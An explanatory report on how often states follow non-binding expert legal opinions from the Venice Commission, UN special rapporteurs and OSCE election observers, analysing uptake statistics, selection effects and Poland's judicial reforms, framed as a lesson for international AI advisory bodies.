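# Do non-binding expert legal opinions change what states do, and what follows for international AI bodies?

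## What are non-binding expert opinions, and who issues them to states?

A non-binding expert opinion is a written assessment of a state's laws or conduct by an international body of specialists, which the state has no legal duty to follow. Three long-standing sources are the Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional experts within the Council of Europe; the special rapporteurs of the United Nations, who report on human rights; and the election observers of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). These experts can investigate, criticise and recommend, but they cannot order a government to do anything. Most of the international bodies that now advise governments on the safety of artificial intelligence also lack that power, so the record of the older bodies is relevant to what the newer ones can expect to achieve.

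On 22 September 2023 Shalva Papuashvili, the speaker of Georgia's parliament, asked the Venice Commission for an opinion on draft amendments to the country's election code and to parliament's own rules. Three Commission members and an expert from the OSCE's election office handled the request, and a joint delegation held meetings on 15 and 16 November (Venice Commission, 2023). The opinion came out in December. Parliament then adopted amendments, and on 7 March 2024 the head of a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly asked for a second opinion, on the enacted text, according to the Venice Commission. Agence Europe reported that opinion, which came out on 25 June, under the title *Venice Commission denounces Georgia’s amendments to Election Code and Rules of Procedure*. Georgia was legally free to disregard both opinions.

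Lawyers would class both texts as soft law. Soft law consists of written standards and advice, such as declarations, guidelines and recommendations, that create no legal obligation but that states and courts still cite as a measure of proper conduct. Hard law is binding, and the usual examples are treaties and court judgments. The Venice Commission draws on hard and soft law when it assesses a statute, in proportions that vary from one opinion to the next. In *Evaluation of the European Commission for Democracy through Law (Venice Commission)*, a study for the Council of Europe's internal oversight office, Malan, Guasp Teschendorff and colleagues (2022) list the European Convention on Human Rights and the judgments of international courts among the Commission's hard sources, and the recommendations of Council of Europe organs and the Commission's own guidelines among its soft ones. A government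 that ignores a point based on the Convention may later lose a case before the European Court of Human Rights, a risk it does not face when the point rests only on good practice.

Other institutions have used the Venice Commission's non-binding opinions for conditionality, which means making money, membership or another benefit depend on a state meeting stated conditions. Malan and colleagues report that the European Union referred to the opinions in accession negotiations with Albania and Turkey, and that the International Monetary Fund made them a condition for granting funds to Ukraine, among others. The opinions remain non-binding, but a state that ignores one may lose a loan.

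Much of the recent demand for this advice comes from democratic backsliding, in which an elected government dismantles checks on its power. Governments often do this through ordinary legislation, such as a law changing who appoints judges, which a panel of constitutional lawyers can analyze clause by clause.

### The Venice Commission

Eighteen Council of Europe states founded the Venice Commission, formally the European Commission for Democracy through Law, in May 1990. (The Council, a Strasbourg organisation for human rights and democracy, is separate from the European Union.) Communist governments were falling across Central and Eastern Europe, and the Commission's first task was to help their successors write democratic constitutions. In 2002 it opened full membership to countries outside Europe. Its *Annual report of activities 2022* (2023) lists 61 full members. The United States became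 a full member in April 2013, but in January 2026 the Commission's president regretted the US president's decision to begin withdrawing (*Public statements*).

Each member state appoints one expert and one substitute to the Venice Commission. Under the Council of Europe's *Resolution Res(2002)3 adopting the revised Statute* (2002), they serve four-year terms, which the state may renew. They sit in their individual capacity and may not accept instructions. A state can replace its member mid-term only if the member resigns or the Commission finds that the member can no longer do the job. Most members are senior law professors, judges of supreme or constitutional courts, or current and former members of parliament. They have other careers, and a secretariat of 23 people, most of them in Strasbourg, supports their work.

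The Commission may write general studies on its own initiative, but it can issue an opinion on a particular country only when asked. Its statute allows requests from member states, from participating international organisations such as the EU, and from four parts of the Council of Europe: the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments; the Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments; the Congress of Local and Regional Authorities; and the Secretary General. If one state asks about another, the Commission must inform the second state and, unless the two agree, pass the matter to the Committee of Ministers. The Assembly can ask only in connection with a report it is already preparing. Constitutional courts may also request an amicus curiae brief, a neutral memorandum on comparative and international law, for a pending case.

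The meaning of an opinion depends greatly on who requested it. Malan and colleagues counted 682 opinions between 1995 and October 2021. Member states had requested 478 of them, or 70 percent, and the Parliamentary Assembly 181, or 27 percent. Eastern Europe accounted for 86 percent of the requests. A government that asks for an opinion on its own draft presumably wants technical help or evidence of good conduct, while a request from the Assembly often indicates that other countries are worried. The distinction is not always clear, because outsiders can encourage a government to ask. The Venice Commission reported that two of the 2022 requests about the judiciary, from Croatia and Bulgaria, came after explicit encouragement from the EU's commissioner for justice.

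After the Commission receives a request, its president appoints rapporteurs, the members responsible for the text, usually two to five. They normally visit the country for a few days to meet the authorities, judges and civil society groups. The secretariat then drafts the opinion on the rapporteurs' advice, and the government may comment on the draft. A sub-commission of members with relevant expertise may review it the day before the plenary, the full meeting of members held in Venice four times a year. At the plenary, the members discuss and adopt the opinion, usually with representatives of the country present. Members from outside the Council of Europe cannot vote on questions raised by the Council's statutory bodies. The press and public do not attend, but the Commission posts the adopted opinions on its website within days, as it did after the session described in the Council of Europe's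 *Venice Commission Final 2024 Plenary* (2024).

This process generally takes two to three months, though Malan and colleagues found wide variation. The Assembly asked about Spain's Citizens' Security Law in 2015 but didn't receive an answer until 2021, because elections and a pending constitutional case delayed the work. When time is short, the rapporteurs may review only part of a law. For a Romanian reform of criminal law and procedure, they examined only the 11 articles that had drawn the most public criticism.

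The Venice Commission has an urgent procedure for parliaments that legislate faster than its plenary meets. The Bureau, a steering group of eight members, decides whether to accept the request. The rapporteurs then work for two weeks to a month, and the Commission publishes the result before the plenary has considered it. Urgent opinions rose from two in 2019 to eleven in 2021, then fell to seven in 2022 after the Commission began to apply the test of urgency more strictly. The Commission explained that it did this because speed leaves less room for thorough study and collective debate, and deprives the government of its chance to argue its case before the plenary.

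Georgia is again an example. According to the Venice Commission, the president of the Parliamentary Assembly requested an urgent opinion on 23 December 2024, ten days after the Georgian parliament had amended its laws on demonstrations and administrative offences. Parliament passed further amendments on 6 February 2025, before the experts had reported, and their opinion covered both rounds. According to InterPressNews, a Georgian news agency, the main criticisms were that parliament had rushed the bills through without consulting those concerned and that vague wording gave the authorities too much discretion.

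Until recently the Commission's work on a law usually ended when it published its opinion, unless someone asked it to review the next draft. Malan and colleagues found that it had no systematic way of checking whether states carried out its recommendations. At the end of 2022 it introduced the follow-up opinion, in which rapporteurs compare a revised draft or newly adopted law with their earlier recommendations. The second Georgian opinion on election law was one of these. A follow-up opinion requires a request, like any other opinion, so nobody reviews a country's response automatically. The Commission adopted three in December 2022, on Serbia, Moldova and Kosovo, and twelve of its 47 opinions in 2023 were follow-ups, according to the Venice Commission (2024). The Venice Commission's list of follow-up opinions had reached 33 entries in 2026, with Lithuania, Mongolia and Haiti among the newest.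 The president also discusses the effect of the Commission's opinions with the Committee of Ministers once a year, and the Venice Commission (2024) reported one such meeting in November 2024.

### UN special rapporteurs

A special rapporteur is a single expert with a mandate from the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states. Most mandates cover a theme, such as torture, housing or freedom of expression, and the rest cover one country each. The Council also gives mandates to "independent experts", who work in much the same way, and to working groups of five experts.

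Candidates for rapporteur apply in public. Five diplomats, one from each of the UN's regional groups, draw up a shortlist, the president of the Council proposes a candidate, and the Council approves the choice. A rapporteur serves for three years and may serve one further term. The UN pays expenses but no salary, so rapporteurs are usually professors or practising lawyers who do the work alongside another job. The UN's human rights office lends them a small staff.

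The mandate authorises a rapporteur to act without a referral from a government or UN organ, but the rapporteur needs permission to enter a country. Well over a hundred states have issued standing invitations, which are public promises to accept visits from any thematic rapporteur, although the state and the rapporteur must still agree on dates for each visit. A visit typically lasts one to two weeks. The rapporteur meets officials, activists, prisoners or others relevant to the subject, gives preliminary findings at a press conference on the last day, and later presents a full report with recommendations to the Council. The government sees the draft beforehand so that it can correct factual errors, and it may publish a reply.

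Between visits, rapporteurs write letters, which the UN calls communications. Anyone may send a rapporteur information about an alleged violation, and the victim need not have gone through the national courts first. If harm looks imminent, such as an execution, the rapporteur sends an urgent appeal. For events that have already happened, the rapporteur sends an allegation letter and asks the government to respond within 60 days. Rapporteurs also write letters analysing a bill or a law. These come closest to a Venice Commission opinion, though only one or a few people may sign them and no plenary debates the text. Rapporteurs often write jointly. The UN later publishes the letters along with any replies.

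Rapporteurs also write a thematic report for the Council every year, and many write another for the UN General Assembly. These reports address all states and set out how the rapporteur interprets a right or a new problem. Rapporteurs can then cite that interpretation in letters to individual governments.

### ODIHR and election observation

The OSCE has 57 participating states in Europe, Central Asia and North America. Its Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), in Warsaw, began in 1991 as the Office for Free Elections. ODIHR is best known for observing elections, but it also reviews legislation and works on subjects such as hate crime.

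Election observation is based on a political promise the participating states made in the 1990 Copenhagen Document to invite observers from one another to their national elections. By custom, the government invites ODIHR some months ahead. A small team then visits to judge whether the election needs a handful of experts, a full observation mission or something in between, based on how much confidence parties and civil society have in the process and on what earlier missions found.

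A full mission has three groups. ODIHR selects a core team of a dozen or so specialists, who set up in the capital about six weeks before the vote and study the election law, the campaign, the media and the election administration. Long-term observers arrive soon afterwards and spread across the regions in pairs, where they talk to local officials and candidates and attend rallies. Short-term observers, often several hundred, come for a few days around the vote. They also work in pairs, visiting polling stations and filling in standard forms on the opening, the voting and the count, so that the core team can report how often a given irregularity occurred. Participating states second and pay for most of the long-term and short-term observers.

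The mission publishes a preliminary statement the day after the vote, commonly together with delegations from the parliamentary assemblies of the OSCE and the Council of Europe. Venice Commission experts accompany the Council of Europe delegation as legal advisers. ODIHR's final report follows about two months after the election process ends and closes with a numbered list of recommendations, with the most pressing marked as priorities. The participating states agreed at their 1999 Istanbul summit to follow up promptly on these recommendations, though this commitment is also political, not legal. ODIHR offers to return to present the report. It also comments on draft election laws, often jointly with the Venice Commission, and keeps a public database of past recommendations.

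The table sets the usual procedures side by side.

| | Venice Commission | UN special rapporteurs | ODIHR election observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | Each member state appoints one member and one substitute | The Human Rights Council appoints each rapporteur | ODIHR selects the core team; participating states second most observers |
| Who triggers the work | A state, a Council of Europe organ, a participating international organisation or a court | The rapporteur, often after a complaint; a visit needs the government's consent | The state holding the election, by invitation |
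| What the experts examine | A constitution, a law or a draft | Alleged violations, laws and general conditions under one theme or in one country | The election law, the campaign, the voting and the count |
| How long it takes | Two to three months; two weeks to a month if urgent | Days for an urgent appeal; one to two weeks for a visit, with the report months later | About six weeks before the vote, and some two months from the end of the process to the final report |
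| What they publish | The opinion, usually within days of the plenary | Letters and replies after a delay; visit reports and thematic reports | A preliminary statement the next day, then a final report |
| What happens afterwards | A follow-up opinion if someone requests it; a yearly discussion with the Committee of Ministers | Debate in the Council; further letters and sometimes a return visit | Visits to present the report, legal reviews, a database, and observers at the next election if the state invites them |

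## How often are Venice Commission opinions followed, and what do the counts prove?

The Venice Commission issued 88 opinions between 2018 and 2020, and by its own count states had carried out 19 of them (22 percent) at least in part. Malan and colleagues compiled these numbers from the Commission's internal progress reports, and no better overall figure seems to exist. The 22 percent is an uptake rate, the share of opinions or recommendations that someone has recorded as fully or partly carried out. An uptake rate depends on what the person counting accepts as "carried out" and which opinions or recommendations they include in the total, and it doesn't show whether the advice made any difference.

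### Matching the advice, acting on it, and changing because of it

When people say that a state followed an opinion, they may mean only that the law now matches the advice. Anyone can check this by comparing the two texts, but the drafters may already have been planning similar changes. A more demanding claim is that ministers or legislators read the opinion and used it when they revised the text. Minutes, explanatory notes and interviews can provide evidence of that. Even then, the advice had no causal effect if the state would have done the same thing without it. For example, a ministry could copy a clause from an opinion when a court or a lender was about to demand the same clause.

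In practice these are hard to separate, as a case from Malta illustrates. According to the Council of Europe's *Appendix D* (2022), a set of case studies that accompanies the evaluation, the Parliamentary Assembly asked for an opinion on Malta's institutions after the killing of the journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia, and the Maltese justice minister sent his own request. The opinion came out in December 2018 and proposed, among other things, splitting the Attorney General's two roles. A year later Malta appointed its first State Advocate, who took over one of them, so on this point the law came to match the advice. The government probably acted on the opinion too, since its own minister had asked for it. The causal effect is much less clear, because the killing had caused a public outcry and the Assembly was watching. Malta might have split the roles anyway, perhaps later or in another form.

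### The count for 2018 to 2020

The Commission's progress reports listed opinions that had led to some change in national law. Malan and colleagues sorted these by year and by the body that requested them. The totals in the last row are sums of their yearly figures.

| Year | Requested by states: implemented | Requested by Council of Europe bodies: implemented | All opinions: implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
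| 2018 | 4 of 22 (18%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| 2019 | 4 of 18 (22%) | 0 of 7 (0%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| 2020 | 7 of 25 (28%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Total | 15 of 65 (23%) | 4 of 23 (17%) | 19 of 88 (22%) |

The progress reports did not mention the other 69 opinions, but this doesn't show that states ignored them. Malan and colleagues inferred that implementation was unknown, had not happened yet or had not gone far enough to matter. The true rate would be 100 percent if states had carried out all 69 and 22 percent if they had carried out none, and the data can't narrow that range. Craig (2017), in *Transnational Constitution-Making*, explained that the Commission's Scientific Council, a committee of senior members, had duties that included taking stock of implementation. Five years later, the evaluators still found no systematic procedure for doing so.

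The total number of opinions is also uncertain. For 2018, Malan and colleagues give 30 opinions in their count of implementation, 35 in a table on resources and 14 in a chart that shows amicus curiae briefs separately. The Commission wrote only one or two such briefs that year, so they do not explain the chart's lower total. Depending on which total is used, the 8 implemented opinions make up 27, 23 or 57 percent.

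### Do opinions work better when the state asks for them?

Malan and colleagues conclude that the Commission influences legislation most when national authorities request the opinion. They point out that most of the opinions known to have been implemented since 2018 (15 of 19, or 79 percent) came from state requests. But states also made 65 of the 88 requests (74 percent), so they would account for about 14 of the 19 implemented opinions even if the requesting body made no difference. The evaluators' argument from this count therefore depends on a difference of about one opinion.

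A better comparison is between the two uptake rates, 23 percent for state requests and 17 percent for requests from Council of Europe bodies. The gap is 5.7 percentage points. To judge whether a gap of that size could be chance, one can work out its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would typically vary if the same process produced another batch of opinions. For two proportions p₁ and p₂ from groups of size n₁ and n₂, the formula is

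SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

With 15 of 65 and 4 of 23, the two terms under the root are about 0.0027 and 0.0062, which gives a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small group of 23. A conventional 95 percent interval, about two standard errors either side, runs from 13 points in favour of Council of Europe requests to 24 points in favour of state requests. This interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats every opinion as independent and several of them concerned the same country. Detecting a true gap of 5.7 points reliably (four times out of five, at the usual 5 percent threshold) would take about 1,900 opinions, split between the two groups in the same proportions. That is nearly three times the 682 opinions that the evaluators counted over a quarter of a century.

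The yearly figures give more reason for caution. States followed 4 of the 8 opinions from 2018 that Council of Europe bodies had requested, and 4 of the 22 that states had requested. Over the next two years, they followed none of the 15 requested by Council of Europe bodies and 11 of the 43 requested by states. Time may explain part of this reversal, because the Assembly tends to ask about sensitive laws, which a government may take years to amend, and the 2018 opinions were the oldest when the Commission reported on them. With numbers this small, the reversal could also be due to chance.

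The count has no column for joint requests, so an opinion with two requesters had to go on one side or the other. Malta's 2018 opinion had two requesters. So did a 2018 opinion on Romania's criminal codes, which the Council of Europe says was requested by the country's president and a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly. The evaluators include both countries among their examples of implementation. If both opinions were among the Council of Europe's four successes, moving them to the other side would change that side's rate to 17 of 67 and the Council of Europe's to 2 of 21, widening the gap from 6 percentage points to 16.

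Survey answers give the evaluators only weak support, because they may reflect which kind of opinion people come across more often. Asked how the Commission had helped to uphold the rule of law, outside respondents chose opinions requested by national authorities in 23 percent of answers and opinions requested by others in 9 percent. That ratio, about 2.6 to 1, is also the approximate ratio of states' requests to the Assembly's since 1995. Some civil society organisations, however, told Malan and colleagues that opinions requested by someone other than the government were more relevant to a country's needs.

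A government that asks for advice on its own bill may well be readier to take it, and several Commission members said so in the survey. The count for 2018 to 2020 doesn't disprove this, but it is too small and too rough to confirm it.

### One year, three success rates

The share of opinions counted as followed depends far more on the measure used than on which body requested them. For 2018 the Commission reported that 26 opinions had been "reflected in national legislation or debates", against a target of at least 20. It also reported 14 cases under a new indicator, which required evidence that a state had adopted or amended a constitution or law in line with common standards after a Commission recommendation. The breakdown by requesting body lists only 8 of that year's opinions as implemented. Divided by the 30 opinions of 2018, the three figures come to 87, 47 and 27 percent.

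The highest figure includes opinions that were only debated, so an opinion counts even if a minister denounces it in parliament. The gap is wider for 2019, when the Commission counted all 26 opinions it delivered as reflected in legislation or debates, while the evaluators could find only 4 recorded as implemented. Malan and colleagues report that Ukrainians widely discussed the 2019 opinion on their language law. Such discussion is a kind of influence, particularly where journalists and opposition parties have few other independent sources, but it is not a change in the law.

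The difference between 14 and 8 is harder to explain. The 14 may include laws that states passed in 2018 in response to older opinions, whereas the 8 cover only opinions issued in 2018. A law can follow an opinion from the year before, as Albania's July 2019 law on citizens' legislative initiatives did. If the 14 include such laws, 14 divided by 30 is not a true proportion, because the two numbers refer to different sets of opinions. After 2018 the Commission stopped giving a number for this indicator and described examples instead.

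### Counting recommendations instead of opinions

An opinion usually contains several recommendations, and a state can accept the easy ones and reject the rest. The opinion on Malta proposed changes to how the country appoints judges, to the Attorney General's office, to the pay and research support of members of parliament, and to the powers of both the president and the prime minister. A count of opinions has to record one result for Malta, however many of these proposals it adopted. The Council of Europe lists seven recommendations in the opinion on Ukraine's education law, from improving the teaching of Ukrainian to exempting private schools from the new language rules. Malan and colleagues describe 16 percent of the "recommendations" of 2019 as implemented, but the table behind that figure counts opinions.

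Moldova is a rare case in which someone outside the Commission and the government checked the recommendations in one opinion one by one. In 2017 its parliament replaced proportional representation with a mixed system, in which voters elect some members from single-seat constituencies. The Venice Commission and ODIHR had reviewed the bill together and advised against the change, but they also suggested many improvements in case parliament went ahead. Promo-LEX (2018), a Moldovan election-monitoring association, checked 32 recommendations and found that the authorities had implemented 12. Of the other 20, 14 were partly fulfilled and 6 were not fulfilled, according to EPDE's *Promo-LEX Analysis on level of implementation of the recommendations* (2018), from a European network of election observers.

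These figures give an uptake rate of 38 percent if only full implementation counts, 81 percent if partial implementation counts as well, or 59 percent if each partial case earns half a point. Parliament claimed 100 percent. Promo-LEX said that parliament had reached this figure by marking itself generously on every recommendation it considered and leaving some out. Promo-LEX was not neutral either, as it had campaigned on the issue and commissioned polls about the new system, but it published its reasoning, so others could check it.

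The Moldovan count also weighted every recommendation equally. The advice not to change the electoral system at all was surely more important than the advice on how to draw a particular constituency, but a government could score well by following advice of the second kind while defying the first. Some recommendations are too vague to code with confidence. For example, the experts wanted a broad consensus before any reform, and parliament and Promo-LEX disagreed about whether Moldova had one. Putting a recommendation into law also doesn't ensure that officials apply it properly. Promo-LEX examined seven recommendations that parliament had written into law and the authorities had applied, and found that the authorities had applied five of them late or in breach of the law.

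No one appears to have coded the Venice Commission's opinions as a whole in this way, before the evaluation or since. The closest standing system is an indicator the EU uses for countries that receive money to prepare for membership. Under the European Commission's *IPA III Results Framework Indicator Methodology Note* (2024), officials count Venice Commission recommendations as fully implemented, partly implemented or not implemented. This is better than a single yes or no, but the headline figure is a cumulative number, not a share, so it can keep rising while the uptake rate falls. It also covers only recommendations that states implemented with EU support, so it is a poor guide to what the Venice Commission's advice achieves by itself.

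Strict counts of similar advice can produce very low figures. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives each member state yearly recommendations on the rule of law, and Liberties, a network of civil liberties groups, tracks them. Its *European Commission's Rule of Law Report 2025 Gap Analysis* (2025) reports that the share classed as fully implemented fell from 11 percent in 2023 to 6 percent in both 2024 and 2025. The 2025 share amounted to nine recommendations, six of them in Slovenia and Czechia. The Venice Commission's higher figure of 22 percent doesn't show that governments listen to it more, because that figure is for whole opinions and includes partial implementation, while the Liberties figures are for single recommendations and include only full implementation.

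### What members and outsiders believe

Because the records were so thin, Malan and colleagues also surveyed members of the Venice Commission and a wider group they called beneficiaries, which included national officials, diplomats, academics and civil society organisations. Forty-two members replied. The beneficiaries returned 108 questionnaires, but only 60 to 80 were complete enough to use on most questions.

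The members were much more positive. Asked how far changes in rule-of-law legislation and practice were attributable to the Commission, 44 percent said "to a large extent" and another 44 percent "to some extent". When the beneficiaries were asked a similar question about their own countries, 18 percent said the Commission had contributed to substantial reforms, 29 percent only to partial ones and 26 percent to almost none, while 27 percent did not know.

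Some of this difference is to be expected when people grade their own work. But the questions also differed, and a member who sees opinions for dozens of countries may remember the successes, while an official sees only one country. The beneficiaries were also an odd sample. Belgium, France, Kosovo, Latvia, Portugal, Switzerland and Turkey supplied over a third of them, and of these seven only Turkey is among the 13 countries that have received 20 or more opinions. Many respondents therefore had few opinions to judge by, which may be why so many answered "don't know".

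When asked whether their country had applied the Commission's recommendations, 23 percent of beneficiaries said to a large extent, 27 percent to some extent and 5 percent not at all. The rest did not know or said that their country had received no opinions. These results look far better than an uptake rate of 22 percent, but the question sets a lower bar, since a respondent whose country had received fifty opinions and amended one law could honestly answer "to some extent".

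The interviews have a similar weakness. Of the 120 people interviewed, 45 were Commission members, secretariat staff or other Council of Europe staff, and Malan and colleagues acknowledged a potential positive bias. A deeper problem is that anyone asked how much change is "attributable" to advice has to guess what the country would have done without it, which a constitutional judge or a ministry official can't observe any more than an outside researcher can. The interviews are better evidence of whether officials read and used an opinion.

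### Selection effects

Even if a large, careful count found that states carried out more of the opinions they requested themselves, this could be a selection effect, a misleading pattern that arises because the states that seek or receive advice already differ from the others. Political scientists have argued about the same problem in research on treaties.

By the mid-1990s, some scholars had observed that states comply with most of their treaty obligations and concluded that threats of punishment were largely unnecessary. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom disagreed in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they already intended to do, so compliance is easy and proves very little. They called a treaty deep if it required states to depart far from what they would have done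 without it. They expected deep treaties to need stronger enforcement because each party has more to gain by cheating.

Later work tried to measure how much of the compliance was due to selection. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, governments promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons (2000) had found that governments that accepted this obligation were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) used a statistical model that allowed for unobserved differences between states that accepted it and states that did not, and found that the commitment itself had little effect. On her account, the treaty mainly screened out states that were unlikely to comply. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that a treaty can both screen and constrain, and that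 von Stein's model relied on doubtful assumptions. They still found an effect when they compared signatories with otherwise similar non-signatories. Both sides accepted that raw compliance rates were not enough, but they got different answers about the same treaty because they corrected for selection differently.

Governments choose whether to request an opinion, as they choose whether to sign a treaty. A request commits them to nothing, but those that make one may already be willing to amend their bill. The Assembly tends to request opinions on countries where something has gone wrong. This difference could distort a comparison of uptake rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 cooperative governments each ask for advice on a flawed bill. Sixty would have fixed the flaw anyway, and 65 do with the advice. The Assembly asks about the bills of 100 hostile governments, of which 5 would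 have fixed the flaw unprompted and 15 do after the opinion. The uptake rates are 65 and 15 percent, but the advice changed five outcomes in the cooperative group and ten in the hostile one.

Malan and colleagues found that states had sometimes requested an opinion immediately after a Council of Europe body had done so, which suggested that they feared for their reputation. The EU and the Council of Europe's Secretary General often prefer the state to ask, because they think it is then more likely to accept the result. Some interviewees said that governments wanted an opinion only to legitimise what they had already decided, and would ignore whatever did not suit them. State requests come from a mixture of willing, pressured and cynical governments, so the comparison by requesting body does not show whether the Assembly would get better results by persuading a reluctant government to make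 the request itself.

Outside pressure also makes uptake rates hard to interpret. According to the evaluators, Commission recommendations led to Ukraine's High Anti-Corruption Court, and Ukraine has largely implemented the Commission's advice. They add that the EU and the International Monetary Fund supported this through conditions on their financial assistance. A lender might have insisted on a similar court without any opinion, or the opinion might have given the lender a precise and credible demand to make, and the uptake rate would be the same either way.

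Researchers also choose which cases to study. *Concern for the Rule of Law*, an academic article on judicial reform, draws on selected Council of Europe states to identify areas in which the Commission had a decisive impact. Studies like this can trace how an opinion reached the people drafting a law, which a table of percentages can't do. But cases chosen because the Commission intervened in an important reform don't show how often its interventions succeed.

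### Influence that the counts miss

Most of the problems so far make the Commission look more influential than it may be, but others make it look less influential. Under one procedure, the rapporteurs share a preliminary opinion in confidence with whoever requested it before the plenary meets, because a draft is much easier to change than an enacted law. If the ministry then corrects the bill, the published opinion may contain fewer criticisms, and the change may never appear in a count of implemented recommendations. The Commission also advises by telephone and by letter, and a count of opinions does not include letters. Malan and colleagues report that Ukrainian authorities valued a joint letter from the Commission and the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body during a dispute over their Constitutional Court.

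Governments may also change course without receiving an opinion. Drafters can consult the Commission's published guidelines, or its advice to a neighbouring country, and avoid the same problems. Politicians and civil society groups in Bulgaria and Moldova cited an opinion that the Commission had written for Armenia on the Istanbul Convention, a treaty on violence against women. By February 2021 the European Court of Human Rights had also referred to Commission documents in about 250 judgments and decisions. These citations do not prove that the documents changed the outcomes, but any influence they had would reach states through binding rulings and would not be recorded as implementation of an opinion.

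Sometimes the domestic institution that acts is not the one the Commission criticized. In Romania, the Constitutional Court, not parliament, struck down criminal law provisions the Commission had objected to. The evaluators counted this as implementation, and the law did end up closer to the Commission's advice. A researcher studying whether governments listen to the Commission would have to code it differently.

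Delay is probably the largest source of undercounting. Malan and colleagues note that recommendations often take several years to implement, yet their table covers opinions that were at most about three years old. In Moldova, for example, the mixed electoral system was in force when Promo-LEX published its count in January 2018, and the main advice had been rejected. In 2019 a newly elected parliament returned to proportional representation, and the evaluators list that year's electoral amendments among those that followed Commission opinions. The same advice would therefore have been counted as rejected in 2018 but followed in 2020. The change of majority may have mattered more than the opinion, so the later count would be more complete but no better as evidence that the opinion caused the reform.

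A low uptake rate can also reflect problems with the advice itself or a government's inability to act on it. Several interviewees said that states could not carry out certain recommendations without first amending their constitutions, and that the Commission had not always realised this when it wrote them. Other governments lacked the money or staff, or lost power before they could act. One respondent complained that important recommendations usually arrived after parliament had passed the law. Inaction in these cases does not mean that the government considered the advice and rejected it.

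In 2022 the Venice Commission introduced follow-up opinions, which it says make the impact of its recommendations more visible. Its secretariat also reports to the plenary on what states have done about earlier opinions. For individual laws, these are much better evidence than a line in a progress report. But if a government has changed nothing since the original opinion, the rapporteurs have little to examine, so an uptake rate calculated from follow-up opinions alone would probably be too high.

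## Did the Venice Commission change what Poland did?

Poland allows a closer test of the Venice Commission's influence than an uptake rate does, because the Commission advised two governments with opposite aims on the same institutions. Law and Justice (PiS), a national-conservative party, governed from November 2015 to December 2023 and brought Poland's main judicial bodies under political influence. Donald Tusk's centrist coalition then took office promising to restore their independence. The Commission issued at least eleven opinions across the two periods. Comparing their dates with those of court orders and financial penalties makes it clearer what prompted each change Poland made.

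Much of the detail about recent years comes from Adam Bodnar, a law professor who was justice minister from December 2023 to July 2025. He requested some of the opinions, so he is a participant as well as an expert.

### The Constitutional Tribunal, 2015 and 2016

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal has 15 judges, elected by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, and it can strike down laws. In the autumn of 2015 the outgoing parliament elected five judges, two of them for seats that would not become vacant until December. The new PiS majority refused to recognise any of the five and elected five of its own, whom President Andrzej Duda swore in. The Tribunal then ruled that three of the earlier elections were lawful, which left room for only two of the PiS judges. PiS rejected that ruling, and the dispute over those three seats has not ended (Szczerbiak, 2026, *What is at stake in Poland's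 constitutional tribunal dispute?*).

On 22 December 2015 parliament passed a law requiring the Tribunal to have 13 judges for a full-bench ruling, to decide by a two-thirds majority, and to hear cases in the order they arrived. The Tribunal's president recognised at most twelve sitting judges, so the full bench could not meet unless he admitted the three whose election the Tribunal had found unlawful. The foreign minister, Witold Waszczykowski, asked the Venice Commission for an opinion the day after the vote. An article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026) called the speed of this request striking. Duda signed the law on 28 December, before the Commission had given its opinion, and it took effect the same day.

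The Commission adopted its opinion on 11 March 2016. It advised the authorities to respect the Tribunal's rulings, which meant seating the three judges elected in October, and to remove the rules that would paralyse the Tribunal. It also criticised the previous parliament for filling two seats too early, and suggested that in the long run a qualified majority should elect the judges. Two days earlier, the Tribunal had struck down the December law. The government refused to publish that ruling, saying the judges had ignored the new procedure. Prime Minister Beata Szydło passed the opinion to the speaker of the Sejm, who appointed a panel of experts to study it.

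In July 2016 parliament passed a new law that dropped the two-thirds majority and lowered the quorum to 11. The Council of Europe's Secretary General asked for a second opinion, and in October the Commission found that the improvements were too limited and that other provisions would still obstruct the Tribunal. No Polish government representative attended the plenary session that adopted the opinion. In December Duda appointed Julia Przyłębska, a PiS nominee, as the Tribunal's president, and the three judges never took their seats.

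The July law moved towards the March opinion on two points. But by then the Tribunal had ruled against the same provisions and the European Commission was pressing for changes, so it is impossible to tell how much the opinion contributed. The government gave up nothing on the central matter, control of the disputed seats. A researcher doing a simple count could still record this as a partly implemented opinion that the state had requested.

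Iain Cameron, the Commission's Swedish member, writes in *The role of the Venice Commission in strengthening the Rule of Law* (2021) that the Commission has the best chance of influence when a government genuinely wants advice and asks well before it acts. Governments are less willing to consider alternatives when the issue has immediate political significance. This explanation fits Poland, which asked for advice after the vote, about a court that could have blocked the rest of the government's programme.

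### The later opinions under PiS

The Commission gave four more opinions on Polish laws before the 2023 election. The Parliamentary Assembly requested the first three, and the speaker of the Polish Senate requested the last.

| Subject and date | Main advice | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| Police surveillance, June 2016 | Protect lawyers' communications with clients; have an independent body check police access to phone and internet records | Parliament left the system largely as it was; in May 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found that it violated the right to privacy |
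| Prosecution service, December 2017 | Separate the justice minister from the prosecutor general, or stop the minister intervening in individual cases | PiS kept the offices joined; Bodnar later held both while his government promised to split them |
| Courts, December 2017 | Let judges choose the judicial members of the National Council of the Judiciary; do not retire sitting Supreme Court judges early | Parliament rejected both points that month, then reversed the early retirements in November 2018 |
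| Judicial discipline, January 2020 | Drop the new penalties for judges who question the status of other judges | The Senate rejected the bill, but the Sejm overrode it and Duda signed it |

The National Council of the Judiciary nominates judges for the president to appoint, and 15 of its 25 members must be judges. Until 2017, other judges elected those 15. On 8 December 2017, the Sejm voted to choose them itself, while the Venice Commission was meeting to adopt its opinion against the change. European courts later found that the new council lacked independence. This cast doubt on all the judges it had nominated, whom many Poles call "neo-judges".

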